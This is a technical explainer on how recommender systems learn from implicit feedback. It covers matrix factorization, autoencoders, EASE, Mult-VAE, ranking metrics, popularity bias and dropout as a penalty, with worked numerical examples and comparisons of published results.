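# Robustness and learned representations in recommender systems

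## How a recommender learns from records of behaviour

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the films on a streaming service, the products in a shop or the posts in a feed. Content-based systems describe each item by its attributes, such as a film's genre and cast, and match those to a profile of the user. Collaborative filtering needs no descriptions because it uses the record of who watched or bought what, and assumes that people who agreed in the past will continue to agree. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, judged collaborative filtering generally more accurate but identified one weakness, the cold start problem, which is that a new user or item has no record to work from.

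### The interaction matrix

Collaborative filtering starts from an interaction matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. Each cell holds 1 if the user clicked, watched or bought the item and 0 otherwise. A small matrix for four viewers and five programmes might look like this.

| | Space documentary | Nature series | Crime drama | Spy thriller | Cooking contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
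| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 1s are implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a service records without asking whether the person liked anything. Star ratings, by contrast, are explicit feedback. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television shows entirely from viewing records, and were careful about what one can infer from such records.

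Ben's 0 under the nature series may mean that he dislikes nature programmes, that he never came across this one, or that it was on while he was at work. Ratings have this problem to a lesser degree, because people give one star as well as five. Hu and colleagues point out that ignoring the 0s doesn't solve the problem, since most of the evidence of dislike is among them. A system trained only on the 1s would have no examples of dislike to learn from. The usual compromise is to count every observed interaction as positive and every unobserved one as negative. *ANCHOR* (2026), a framework that simulates mistaken clicks with software agents, describes this as the typical reading.

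A 0 is a false negative if the user likes the item or would like it. In *Correct and Weight*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on Amazon book data with 135,109 users, 115,172 books and about 4 million interactions. The average user interacted with about 30 books, and 99.97% of the matrix is 0. No user has considered and rejected all the other books, so a great many of these 0s could be false negatives.

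A 1 doesn't always mean that the user liked the item, either. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (2025) gives accidental clicks and clickbait as examples of false positives. Hu and colleagues add presents bought for someone else and programmes that played while the viewer was asleep. Repeat viewing is also a poor guide to how much someone likes something, since a person may watch their favourite film once and a series they quite like every week. Repetition does give more confidence that the first viewing was no accident, and Hu and colleagues built their model around this distinction between strength of liking and confidence.

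### Embeddings and matrix factorization

Matrix factorization gives every user and every item an embedding, a short list of learned numbers (papers also write "latent features" or "factors"). The predicted preference of user $u$ for item $i$ is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_{k} p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$$

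Suppose training has produced the embedding (0.9, 0.1) for Ben, (0.8, 0.3) for the nature series and (0.1, 0.9) for the crime drama. Then:

- Ben and the nature series: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
- Ben and the crime drama: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Both cells in the table contain 0, but the model now ranks one programme far above the other. The difference comes from people like Ana, who watched both the nature series and the space documentary that Ben watched.

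In a toy case, the first number can be read as "likes factual programmes", although nobody gave it that label. Koren and colleagues expect some factors to match obvious contrasts, such as comedy against drama, and others to be completely uninterpretable. Real embeddings are also longer. Hu and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 200 numbers, and Yin and colleagues use 64.

The numbers come from minimising an error over the whole table. In the version that Hu and colleagues proposed, the quantity to minimise is

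$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(x_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert^2\Big), \qquad c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

where $x_{ui}$ is the 0 or 1 in the matrix and $r_{ui}$ is the amount of viewing behind it (0.7 for someone who watched 70% of a show, 2 for someone who watched it twice). The term with $\lambda$ penalises large embeddings, which keeps the model from fitting accidents of the training data. The weight $c_{ui}$ carries the confidence. Hu and colleagues got good results with $\alpha = 40$, so a 0 has weight 1 and a single complete viewing has weight 41.

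The model's prediction of 0.75 for Ben and the nature series differs from the recorded 0 by 0.75, which adds 0.75², or about 0.56, to the training loss. An error of the same size on a programme Ben had watched once would add 41 times as much, about 23. The 0s therefore affect the embeddings only weakly, and a prediction like 0.75 can remain after training. The recommender needs such predictions, because a model that matched every 0 exactly would have nothing to recommend.

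The sum runs over every pair of user and item, which easily reaches a few billion terms. Hu and colleagues hold the item embeddings fixed and solve exactly for the best user embeddings, then hold the user embeddings fixed and solve for the item embeddings. They typically stop after about ten rounds. Because nearly all the weights equal 1, they can avoid computing each term separately, which keeps the running time proportional to the number of recorded interactions.

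### Autoencoders

Another way to get embeddings is with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. In *Deep Learning based Recommender System*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2018) describe the network's narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, as a compact representation of the input.

For a recommender, the input can be one row of the interaction matrix. The encoder, the first half of the network, compresses Ben's row, (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), into a few numbers at the bottleneck, which serve as his embedding. The decoder, the other half, expands them into a score for every programme. Training adjusts both halves until the scores resemble the original row, and this is the reconstruction objective. Since the bottleneck is too small to store each row separately, the network does best by storing regularities that many rows share. These regularities produce a high score for a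 programme Ben has not yet watched.

Liang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, used this design at a realistic size. On a dataset of 20,108 films, their network narrows from 20,108 inputs through a hidden layer of 600 numbers to 200, then widens through another hidden layer of 600 to 20,108 scores. Adding more hidden layers did not improve the results. Liang and colleagues note that with a linear decoder trained on squared error, the design reduces to matrix factorization.

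The practical difference between matrix factorization and an autoencoder is in how they handle new users. Matrix factorization normally has to solve a new optimisation problem to get an embedding for a user who was absent from training, whereas an autoencoder only needs to pass the user's history through its encoder and decoder. A typical risk with autoencoders is that they can score well on reconstruction by copying their input, and so learn little about users' tastes.

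### Scoring a ranking

In a held-out test, researchers hide part of the record, train the recommender on the rest and check how near the top of each user's list the hidden interactions appear. Yin and colleagues hid 20% of the interactions and removed each user's training items from the list before scoring, since those would otherwise take up the top places. Liang and colleagues trained their model without some users, then gave it 80% of each of those users' histories and tested how well it ranked the remaining 20%. They consider this test harder and more realistic, and it does seem closer to what a service faces when somebody signs up.

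Two measures dominate. Write $H_u$ for the held-out items of user $u$, and $\text{rank}(i)$ for the position of item $i$ in the list. Recall@K is the share of the held-out items that appear in the first K places:

$$\text{Recall@}K(u) = \frac{|\{i \in H_u : \text{rank}(i) \le K\}|}{|H_u|}$$

NDCG@K, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also takes the position into account. Each hit earns less the further down it stands, and the total is then divided by the best total that any ordering could reach:

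$$\text{DCG@}K(u) = \sum_{\substack{i \in H_u \\ \text{rank}(i) \le K}} \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}(i))}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}K(u) = \frac{\text{DCG@}K(u)}{\sum_{r=1}^{\min(K,|H_u|)} \frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)}}$$

For example, a user might have three held-out programmes, two of which appear in the recommender's list of five, in first and fourth place.

| Place | Held-out item? | Value of a hit here | Earned |
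|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | no | 0.631 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 5 | no | 0.387 | 0 |

Recall@5 is 2/3, or 0.67. DCG@5 is 1.431, and the best possible total for three items is 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. NDCG@5 is therefore 1.431/2.131, which happens to be 0.67 too. If the two hits drop to fourth and fifth place, Recall@5 stays at 0.67 but NDCG@5 falls to 0.38. Papers report the averages of these metrics over all users.

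Those figures are hard to compare between papers. Liang and colleagues calculate Recall by dividing the number of held-out items in the top K by the smaller of K and the total number of held-out items, so that a perfect list always scores 1. For the list above, Recall@2 is 0.33 by the formula of Yin and colleagues and 0.50 by that of Liang and colleagues. Results also vary with the software used. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared the NDCG that different code libraries compute and found that seven count every held-out item as equally relevant, while two others weight items by their ratings. One library returned 0.463 where the correct value was 0.093, because its code did not divide by the best possible total. *Eval4DiRec* (2026), an evaluation framework for recent recommenders, computes all metrics in one shared module for this reason, and fixes K at 20 throughout.

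In this literature, "accuracy" means scores of this kind. The ambiguity of the 0s affects these scores too. If a model's top recommendation is a book that the user would have loved but never came across, the test counts it as a miss.

### Three procedures with one name

Researchers use "denoising" to mean three different things. Ana's row, with 1s under the space documentary and the nature series, is enough to show how they differ.

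In denoising training, the model receives a row with some entries deliberately removed, such as the 1 under the nature series, and learns to output the complete row. Liang and colleagues drop input entries at random with probability 0.5 in their denoising autoencoder. They found that without this step, the autoencoder was extremely prone to overfitting.

Data cleaning aims to correct errors that were in the record from the start. For example, Ana's nephew may have chosen the nature series while visiting. A cleaning method should then delete that 1 or give it less weight. Nobody has marked which 1s are wrong, so the methods rely on assumptions. T-CE, a method that *ANCHOR* describes, is based on the assumption that an interaction the model fits badly is probably noise.

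Diffusion models add noise to the row in many small steps until little of the original remains, and train a network to reverse the process. To recommend items, the system applies that network repeatedly to restore the row a little at a time, then ranks the items by their final scores.

Denoising training and diffusion both treat the recorded row as the right answer, so if the nephew's programme is in the record, both train the model to put it back. Only data cleaning allows for the record itself being wrong. The literature often blurs this distinction. *Learning Robust Recommenders from Noisy Implicit Feedback via GMM-Weighted Bayesian Transition Matrix* (2026) lists pruning and diffusion side by side as approaches to denoising, and *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems* (2025) discusses autoencoders under the same heading as methods that drop or reweight interactions,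 though as a separate group. Grouping them is partly justified, because a model trained on damaged rows depends less on any single entry, which may well reduce the effect of a stray click. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) accordingly counts denoising autoencoders among the remedies for noisy interactions, but puts them in a different category from "purification", its word for finding and correcting bad entries.

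### Mistakes and attacks

Natural noise is unintended error, such as a misclick, a gift or an account shared by a household. Poisoning means adding or changing training data, for example through fake user profiles, to alter what the system recommends. Content manipulation means changing an item's text or image so that a trained model ranks it differently.

Robustness is the degree to which recommendations stay stable under such disturbances, and it is meaningful only for a stated kind and amount of disturbance. Zhang, Cao and colleagues formally define a recommender as robust if its performance on the test set changes by no more than a chosen tolerance under every disturbance of the training data up to a chosen size. This excludes changes made after training, such as a seller rewriting a product description. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues,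 2026) uses a broader definition that includes attacks on item descriptions, so a system can be robust under one definition but not the other. Such attacks matter more now that many recommenders use text.

### The order of the work

The training objective is the first thing to consider when building or judging a recommender, because it shapes the embeddings that everything else depends on. In tests by Yin and colleagues on book data, matrix factorization reached a Recall@20 of 0.067 with BPR, a long-established objective that trains the model to rank observed items above unobserved ones. With their own objective, which corrects for false negatives, it reached 0.163. The comparison somewhat favours the new objective, because its inventors ran all the tests and the BPR runs used the raw dot product while the others first scaled the embeddings to equal length. Part of the gain may therefore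 come from the scaling. The gap was also much narrower on their smallest dataset, of health products, at 0.163 with BPR against 0.191 with the new objective. How much the choice of model matters also depends on the objective. On the book data under BPR, a more elaborate graph-based model reached 0.098, and a variant of it with an extra training term reached 0.127. Under the new objective, all three models scored between 0.163 (matrix factorization) and 0.166 (the graph-based model).

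After training a model, the next step is to inspect its features to see what the embeddings record about people and items. The step after that is to remove mistaken interactions from the data. Testing and defending against deliberate manipulation come later because a fake profile and an honest user with eccentric tastes can look much alike in the matrix, and a defence that cannot distinguish them will remove real users. The last step is to check safety, which neither Recall nor NDCG measures. A safe system avoids exposing people to items, or to patterns of repeated exposure, that are likely to harm them.

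## Training a model to rebuild a user's history

A service already knows what its users have watched, but training a model to output those records is useful if the model can't copy them. Suppose a model has to fill in Ana's cell for the nature series from the rest of her row, which contains a single 1, under the space documentary. It can only succeed by learning that people who watch the documentary tend to watch the series, which also raises the series' score for Ben.

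A model with enough capacity has an easier way to rebuild the row, which is to predict each item from itself. The simplest case is a linear model with one weight for every pair of items. Write $X$ for the interaction matrix and $B_{ij}$ for the weight from item $i$ to item $j$. A user's score for an item adds up the weights from everything that user has watched:

$$s_{uj} = \sum_i x_{ui} B_{ij}, \qquad \text{or } S = XB \text{ for all users at once}$$

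Training minimises $\lVert X - XB\rVert_F^2$, the sum of squared differences between $X$ and $XB$ over all cells. If $B$ is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, $XB$ equals $X$ and the loss is zero.

Take a heist film and a western, each with 10 viewers, 6 of whom watched both. Multiplying $X^\top X$ gives the co-occurrence matrix, with each film's viewers on the diagonal and the shared viewers off it:

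$$G = X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without any constraint or penalty, the best $B$ here is the identity matrix. Each film predicts itself with weight 1 and the other with weight 0, even though most viewers of one film also watched the other. In a full catalogue, every unwatched item would tie at a score of 0, so the model would have a perfect training loss but its recommendations would be no better than chance.

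Neural networks have the same tendency. Liang and colleagues saw a plain autoencoder overfit because it put all the probability on items already in the input. *Training Deep AutoEncoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, 2017) reports rapid overfitting on 98 million Netflix star ratings, with a single layer of only 512 units on each side of the network.

### Narrowing the middle

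A bottleneck of $k$ numbers forces $B$ to be the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. The rank of $B$, which is the number of independent patterns it can contain, is then at most $k$. The identity matrix for $n$ items has rank $n$, so $B$ cannot be the identity if $k$ is less than $n$.

For the two films and $k = 1$, the best $B$ has 0.5 in all four cells. The single number that passes through the bottleneck is in effect a count of the films a person has watched. The model perfectly rebuilds the rows of the 6 people who watched both films, and gives the 8 people who watched only one a score of 0.5 for each film. Its training loss rises from 0 to 4, but it now gives the western a positive score for people who have watched only the heist film.

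### Fixing the diagonal at zero

Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, dropped the bottleneck and banned self-prediction directly. His model, EASE (the initials of the title's first three words, with "autoencoder" counted as two, in reverse order), solves

$$\min_B \; \lVert X - XB \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } \operatorname{diag}(B) = 0$$

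The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights, and the zero diagonal forces the model to predict each item from the others. Unlike most neural models, EASE has an exact solution. To derive it, add one Lagrange multiplier $\gamma_j$ per item to enforce the constraint, and set the derivative with respect to $B$ to zero:

$$(G + \lambda I)\,B = G - \operatorname{diagMat}(\gamma)$$

where $\operatorname{diagMat}(\gamma)$ is a diagonal matrix holding the multipliers. Now define $P = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}$, so that $G = P^{-1} - \lambda I$. Multiplying both sides by $P$ gives

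$$B = I - P \operatorname{diagMat}(\gamma + \lambda)$$

The diagonal of $B$ must be zero, so $1 - P_{jj}(\gamma_j + \lambda) = 0$ and therefore $\gamma_j + \lambda = 1/P_{jj}$. Substituting this back gives every other weight:

$$B_{ij} = -\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{jj}} \quad (i \neq j)$$

For the two films with $\lambda = 10$, the matrix to invert has 20 on the diagonal and 6 off it:

$$P = \frac{1}{364}\begin{pmatrix} 20 & -6 \\ -6 & 20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{12} = \frac{6}{20} = 0.30$$

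With no penalty, the weight would be 6/10, the share of one film's viewers who also watched the other. A penalty equal to a film's number of viewers halves that weight. The penalty alone would not have stopped the copying, because with $\lambda = 10$ and a free diagonal, each film gets a weight of 0.45 from itself and only 0.16 from the other.

In this symmetrical example, the weight is the number of shared viewers divided by the sum of $\lambda$ and the number of viewers per film. Steck's best values for the penalty $\lambda$ were about 500 on MovieLens-20M (films), 1,000 on Netflix and 200 on the Million Song Data. At 500, our two films would get a weight of 0.012, while two films with 10,000 viewers each and 6,000 in common would get 0.57. The penalty therefore mainly suppresses weights based on small counts. Steck estimates the uncertainty of a count as roughly its square root, so a count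 of 6 shared viewers is uncertain by about 2.4. Adding users reduces the relative uncertainty even if each has watched very little.

The inverse in the formula separates direct associations from indirect ones. For example, each part of a trilogy might have 25 viewers, with 15 shared between parts one and two and 15 between parts two and three. If parts one and three share 9 viewers, EASE without a penalty gives part one a weight of 0 in predicting part three, because part two already accounts for the overlap. If they share only 5, the weight is −0.25. Older neighbourhood methods use the co-occurrence counts directly, so they would treat those 5 viewers as a sign of similarity.

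About 60% of EASE's weights were negative on every dataset Steck tried. When he set them to zero, Recall@20 on MovieLens-20M fell from 0.391 to 0.373, close to the 0.370 of SLIM, an earlier linear model whose weights cannot be negative. Training EASE took less than two minutes on the Netflix data, where Liang and colleagues had needed about two weeks to tune SLIM.

The zero diagonal, which Steck considered the most important part of the design, is only one way to keep the model from copying its input. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss*, trained a linear model with part of its input hidden and compared versions with and without the constraint. The unconstrained version often did better, with a Recall@20 of 0.300 against 0.287 on a small dataset of games, although the two were nearly equal on larger datasets.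 The best unconstrained solutions still had fairly small diagonal entries, so the model does need something to prevent copying.

### Penalising the user codes

Mult-VAE, the variational autoencoder of Liang and colleagues, works on the embedding instead. Its encoder turns a user's row $x_u$ into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of 200 numbers. During training, the model draws the user's code $z_u$ at random from that range and passes it to the decoder, which outputs a probability $\pi_i$ for every item. The model maximises

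$$\mathbb{E}_{z_u}\Big[\sum_i x_{ui} \log \pi_i(z_u)\Big] \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_u \mid x_u)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $q(z_u \mid x_u)$ is the bell-shaped distribution of codes that the encoder gives for this user.

The term in brackets is the multinomial likelihood, which measures reconstruction. The probabilities must sum to 1, so giving more to one item leaves less for the others. Suppose the decoder gives Ben 0.40 for the space documentary, 0.15 for the cooking contest and 0.30 for the nature series. He watched the first two, so his likelihood term is log 0.40 + log 0.15 = −2.81. The maximum is −1.39, reached when the decoder gives 0.5 to each programme he watched and nothing to the rest. Any probability on an unwatched programme lowers this term, so the model keeps the 0.30 on the nature series only if other constraints prevent it from encoding Ben's history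 exactly.

The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the user's range of codes with a prior, the standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\right)$$

A number with mean 2 and spread 0.1 places the user precisely and far from most other users, and it incurs a penalty of 3.8. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the spread is 1, but a number with those values for every user carries no information about any of them. The penalty therefore pulls codes towards the centre and makes them less precise.

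Blurring helps because it makes users' codes overlap. Vuong (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Collaborative Learning in VAE Recommenders*, derived a radius within which a training step on one user also reduces the loss on another. The influence fades as their codes move apart. On complete, unaltered histories, the model mostly shares information between users with similar rows and makes little use of users who are related but further away. A larger $\beta$ increases the overlap, but if $\beta$ is too large, the codes collapse and no longer distinguish users.

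Standard variational autoencoders set $\beta$ to 1. Liang and colleagues argue that this is too strict for recommendation, because its main benefit is generating plausible new users from random codes, which recommenders don't need to do. They start $\beta$ at 0, raise it slowly and record the value at which the ranking score peaks on validation users (people kept out of training for tuning). Then they retrain and stop raising $\beta$ at that value. When $\beta$ continues to 1 instead, the score falls most of the way back to its level without the gradual increase.

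Mult-VAE's success comes partly from the penalty and partly from the random removal of inputs during training, which Liang and colleagues also used in their denoising autoencoder. In *RecVAE*, Shenbin, Alekseev and colleagues (2020) matched the published results with this input noise but fell far short without it. They suggest that random codes make the embeddings more robust, while damaged inputs force the model to predict interactions it can't see. They also found no benefit from raising $\beta$ gradually, and instead used a fixed scale that depends on how much data each user has.

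### Choosing the rank, the penalty and the loss

A low rank is useful mainly because it saves memory. EASE stores a weight for every pair of items. For the 20,108 films of MovieLens-20M, that is about 404 million weights, some 16 times as many parameters as Mult-VAE has. A million items would require a trillion weights, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. EASE also requires inverting a matrix, which with basic methods takes time proportional to the cube of the number of items.

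A low-rank model can be almost as accurate as a full-rank one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models*, built low-rank approximations of EDLAE, a relative of EASE whose penalty grows with an item's popularity. Recall@20 fell from 0.393 at full rank to 0.392 on MovieLens-20M, and from 0.334 to 0.327 on the song data. As they raised the rank from about 1,000 to 10,000, accuracy generally rose and then levelled off at a point that differed between datasets. If validation scores are still rising as the rank increases, the rank is too low.

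These ranks are far above the 200 or so typical of matrix factorization, but Li and colleagues attribute much of factorization's weakness to its penalty. Penalising the size of both user and item embeddings amounts to penalising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths (singular values) of all the patterns in the predicted table. The solution keeps the patterns found in the data and can only weaken them, in a rigid order. Three models of this kind scored between 0.348 and 0.367 on MovieLens-20M, and between 0.205 and 0.270 on the song data, where EASE reached 0.333. EASE penalises the squared weights instead, and its zero diagonal also lets it depart from the patterns in the data.

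A penalty that is too weak gives a low training error but poor validation scores. The damage depends on how much data there is. When Guo and colleagues left out the penalty on squared weights, Recall@20 fell from 0.300 to 0.252 on the games data, which has about 1,000 users, but only from 0.334 to 0.333 on the song data, which has over 570,000. A penalty that is too strong raises the training error as well. In EASE, as $\lambda$ grows very large, the weights approach $G_{ij}/\lambda$, so the model ranks items as raw co-occurrence counts would. In Mult-VAE, if all codes collapse, the decoder can only produce the same list for every user. One warning sign is a score close to that of recommending the most popular items to all users, which on MovieLens-20M is a Recall@20 of 0.162.

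Liang and colleagues compared losses by changing only the likelihood and retuning. On MovieLens-20M, Mult-VAE scored 0.395 with the multinomial, 0.388 with the logistic loss (a separate yes-or-no prediction for each item) and 0.383 with squared error. The standard error was about 0.002, so the multinomial's advantage is real but modest. Squared error, however, gives EASE its exact solution. Because the losses have different scales, they can only be compared by ranking scores on validation users.

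### The tilt towards popular items

The penalty that suppresses small counts also keeps many items out of all users' top recommendations, an effect that neither Recall nor NDCG measures. In *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025) measured coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's top 100. EASE's coverage on MovieLens-20M was 21%.

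Their remedy starts from the propensity of an item, which is the probability that an interaction appears in the record given that the user is interested. People rarely see obscure items, so their propensity is low. A common estimate makes propensity proportional to a power of the item's interaction count $N_i$, and then divides by it. Onishi and colleagues instead use

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha - \beta \log(N_i + 1))}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{p_i}$$

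where $\beta$ here sets how strongly propensity responds to the count, and $\alpha$ places the value 0.5 midway between the rarest and the most popular item on the logarithmic scale. To see the difference, take counts from 1 to 10,000 and set both $\beta$ and the exponent of the power law to 0.5. The power law boosts the rarest item 100 times as much as the most popular one, and the new formula about 8 times. Between items with 2,500 and 10,000 interactions, the power law still makes a twofold difference, while the new formula makes one of about 11%.

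The exact solution with weights is the EASE matrix with each column multiplied by $w_i$, so a service can apply or change the weights without retraining. On MovieLens-20M, coverage rose from 21% to 71%, while Recall@20 went from 0.391 to 0.392. On Netflix, coverage rose from 49% to 85%, again with almost no change in accuracy. Power-law weights reached 99% coverage on MovieLens-20M but cut Recall@20 to 0.293. Rank matters here too, since the new weights raised coverage only to 47% after a reduction to 2,048 dimensions.

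A film counts toward coverage if it appears in even one list, so 71% coverage doesn't imply that exposure is evenly spread. The held-out interactions come from the same popularity-biased record. They can show that the added films displaced few hits, but they provide little evidence of whether users would enjoy those films.

### Linear or deep

In 2018 the evidence seemed to favour non-linear networks. Mult-VAE beat SLIM and matrix factorization, and Kuchaiev and Ginsburg had found that deeper networks predicted star ratings better. With layers of 128 units, their error on later ratings fell from 1.146 with 2 layers to 0.938 with 6, but only to 0.933 with 12. However, extra layers had not helped Liang and colleagues rank items, and a year later EASE, which has no hidden layer, beat Mult-VAE on two of the three datasets they had used.

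The table shows Recall@20 scores. The deep results in the first three rows are from Mult-VAE, and those in the last three are the best that Guo and colleagues list. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tests differ between rows.

| Dataset | EASE | Linear model of Guo and colleagues | Best deep model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-20M | 0.391 | 0.393 | 0.395 (Mult-VAE) |
| Netflix | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.351 (Mult-VAE) |
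| Million Song Data | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.266 (Mult-VAE) |
| Amazon-Books | 0.0710 | 0.0751 | 0.0590 (SSM, graph-based) |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0657 | 0.0685 | 0.0737 (SSM, graph-based) |
| Gowalla | 0.1765 | 0.1845 | 0.1872 (SimpleX) |

Linear models win by a wide margin on songs and books and lose by a smaller one on Yelp2018, which records visits to local businesses. On the other datasets the differences are slight. Steck thinks linear models win on songs because good recommendations there depend on individual taste, since recommending the most popular songs to everyone achieves a Recall@20 of only 0.043. He suspects that a bottleneck of limited size can't represent that much variety, and EASE did recommend obscure songs more often than Mult-VAE. Nobody has offered an equally good explanation for the other datasets. Guo and colleagues point out that Amazon-Books and Yelp2018 both have more items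 than users, which makes associations between items unreliable, but linear models do best on Amazon-Books and worst on Yelp2018.

Researchers at Kent State University led both 2026 comparisons, and they work on linear models themselves. The deep models in Li and colleagues' tests date from 2016 to 2018, and the newest one in Guo and colleagues' table is from 2024. Neither comparison includes RecVAE, which according to Shenbin and colleagues clearly improves on Mult-VAE. A newer network might well close some of the gaps. But for a catalogue of a few tens of thousands of items, EASE takes minutes to train and has one setting to tune, so it makes sense to fit it first and adopt a deep model only if that model beats EASE on the service's own validation users.

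## Choosing how to corrupt the input

EASE prevents copying with a rule about its weights. Denoising training has no such rule and removes part of the input instead. It works as follows:

1. Take a user's row and drop each recorded 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Pass the damaged row to the model, which outputs a score for every item.
3. Compare the scores with the complete row and adjust the weights to reduce the error.
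4. Repeat for all users, many times over, with fresh random drops each time.

Dev, one of the four viewers in the small matrix, watched the nature series and the crime drama. With $p = 0.5$, the model receives four versions of his row equally often: both programmes, only the nature series, only the crime drama, and neither. It can still copy the input when it receives both, but when it receives only the nature series, it has to predict the crime drama from it. After training, the model receives complete rows, which contain more 1s than the damaged ones, so a linear model's weights have to be multiplied by $1-p$ to compensate.

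The usual starting point for this approach in ranking is CDAE, the collaborative denoising autoencoder of Wu, DuBois and colleagues (2016), in *Collaborative Denoising Auto-Encoders for Top-N Recommender Systems*. It was not quite the first denoising autoencoder in collaborative filtering, since *Deep Collaborative Filtering via Marginalized Denoising Auto-encoder* (2015) had appeared four months earlier. Yuan, Yao and Benatallah (2018), in *Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation*, give a formula for CDAE's scores, which in slightly different notation is

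$$\hat{x}_u = f\big(W_2\, h(W_1 \tilde{x}_u + v_u + c_1) + c_2\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_u$ is the damaged row, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constant offsets. The functions $h$ and $f$ can be sigmoids, which map any number to between 0 and 1. Unusually, the model also learns a separate vector $v_u$ for each user. Without the term $W_1 \tilde{x}_u$ and the two functions, the formula is matrix factorization plus offsets.

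A drawback of the user vector is that new users don't have one. *Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity* (Steck, 2020) lists scores from tests by Liang and colleagues, who evaluated their models on new users. On MovieLens-20M, CDAE and Liang and colleagues' denoising autoencoder, which has no user vectors, had similar Recall@20 scores of 0.391 and 0.387. On the Million Song Data, CDAE scored 0.188 and the denoising autoencoder 0.266. The user vectors are a plausible reason for this gap, though the two models differ in other ways.

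It is less clear how much the random drops contribute. Liang and colleagues found them essential, but Yuan and colleagues got almost the same accuracy without them. They hid one item per user, mixed it with 200 items the user had not rated, and counted how often the model ranked it in the top five. On MovieLens-1M, a smaller set of film ratings, CDAE did so for 57.5% of users, and a very similar autoencoder with undamaged input did so for 57.1%. The differences on two other film datasets were just as small. However, the autoencoder with undamaged input had a penalty on the size of its weights, and in a linear model such a penalty can have the same effect as random drops.

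### Dropout as a penalty

Randomly dropping inputs is a form of dropout, a common technique for training neural networks. For a linear model with squared error, one can work out its average effect exactly. Let $B$ be the weights after the correction by $1-p$, and $\tilde{s}_{uj}$ the score that the model gives user $u$ for item $j$ from a damaged row. Averaged over all possible drops, this score equals $s_{uj}$, the score from the complete row. Individual scores vary around that average, and each watched item $i$ adds $\frac{p}{1-p}B_{ij}^2$ to the variance. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average score plus the variance:

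$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_{uj}-\tilde{s}_{uj})^2\big] = (x_{uj}-s_{uj})^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i x_{ui}\,B_{ij}^2$$

Adding this up over users and target items gives the full training objective, where $N_i$ is the number of people who watched item $i$:

$$\lVert X-XB\rVert_F^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i,j} N_i\,B_{ij}^2$$

The randomness has disappeared, leaving a squared penalty on each weight in proportion to the count of the input item. Earlier researchers had already derived this equivalence. Steck drew the consequence for copying, which is that dropout discourages it only as far as this penalty does. The exact solution is

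$$B = I - (G+\Lambda)^{-1}\Lambda, \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = \frac{p}{1-p}N_i$$

and its diagonal is generally not zero.

Take the heist film and the western again, with 10 viewers each and 6 in common. At $p = 0.5$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1, so each film has a penalty of 10. The weights are the same as with a constant penalty of 10 and a free diagonal, with 0.45 from the film itself and 0.165 from the other. Copying outright would fit the complete rows perfectly, but its penalty of 10 per film gives the same loss as predicting 0 for everybody. These weights reduce the loss to about 4.5 per film, and they rely more on copying than on the other film.

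Raising $p$ reduces the copying because the penalty factor grows from 0.11 at $p = 0.1$ to 4 at $p = 0.8$. But the same penalty applies to the useful weights between films. The self-weights reach zero only as $p$ approaches 1, where the other weights vanish too.

Dropout also doesn't shrink weights more when they are based on less data. Two films with 10,000 viewers each and 6,000 in common would get the same weights as our pair, because dropout's penalty grows in proportion to the counts. A constant penalty, like the one in EASE, would shrink the larger pair's weights far less. Steck used both penalties in his experiments.

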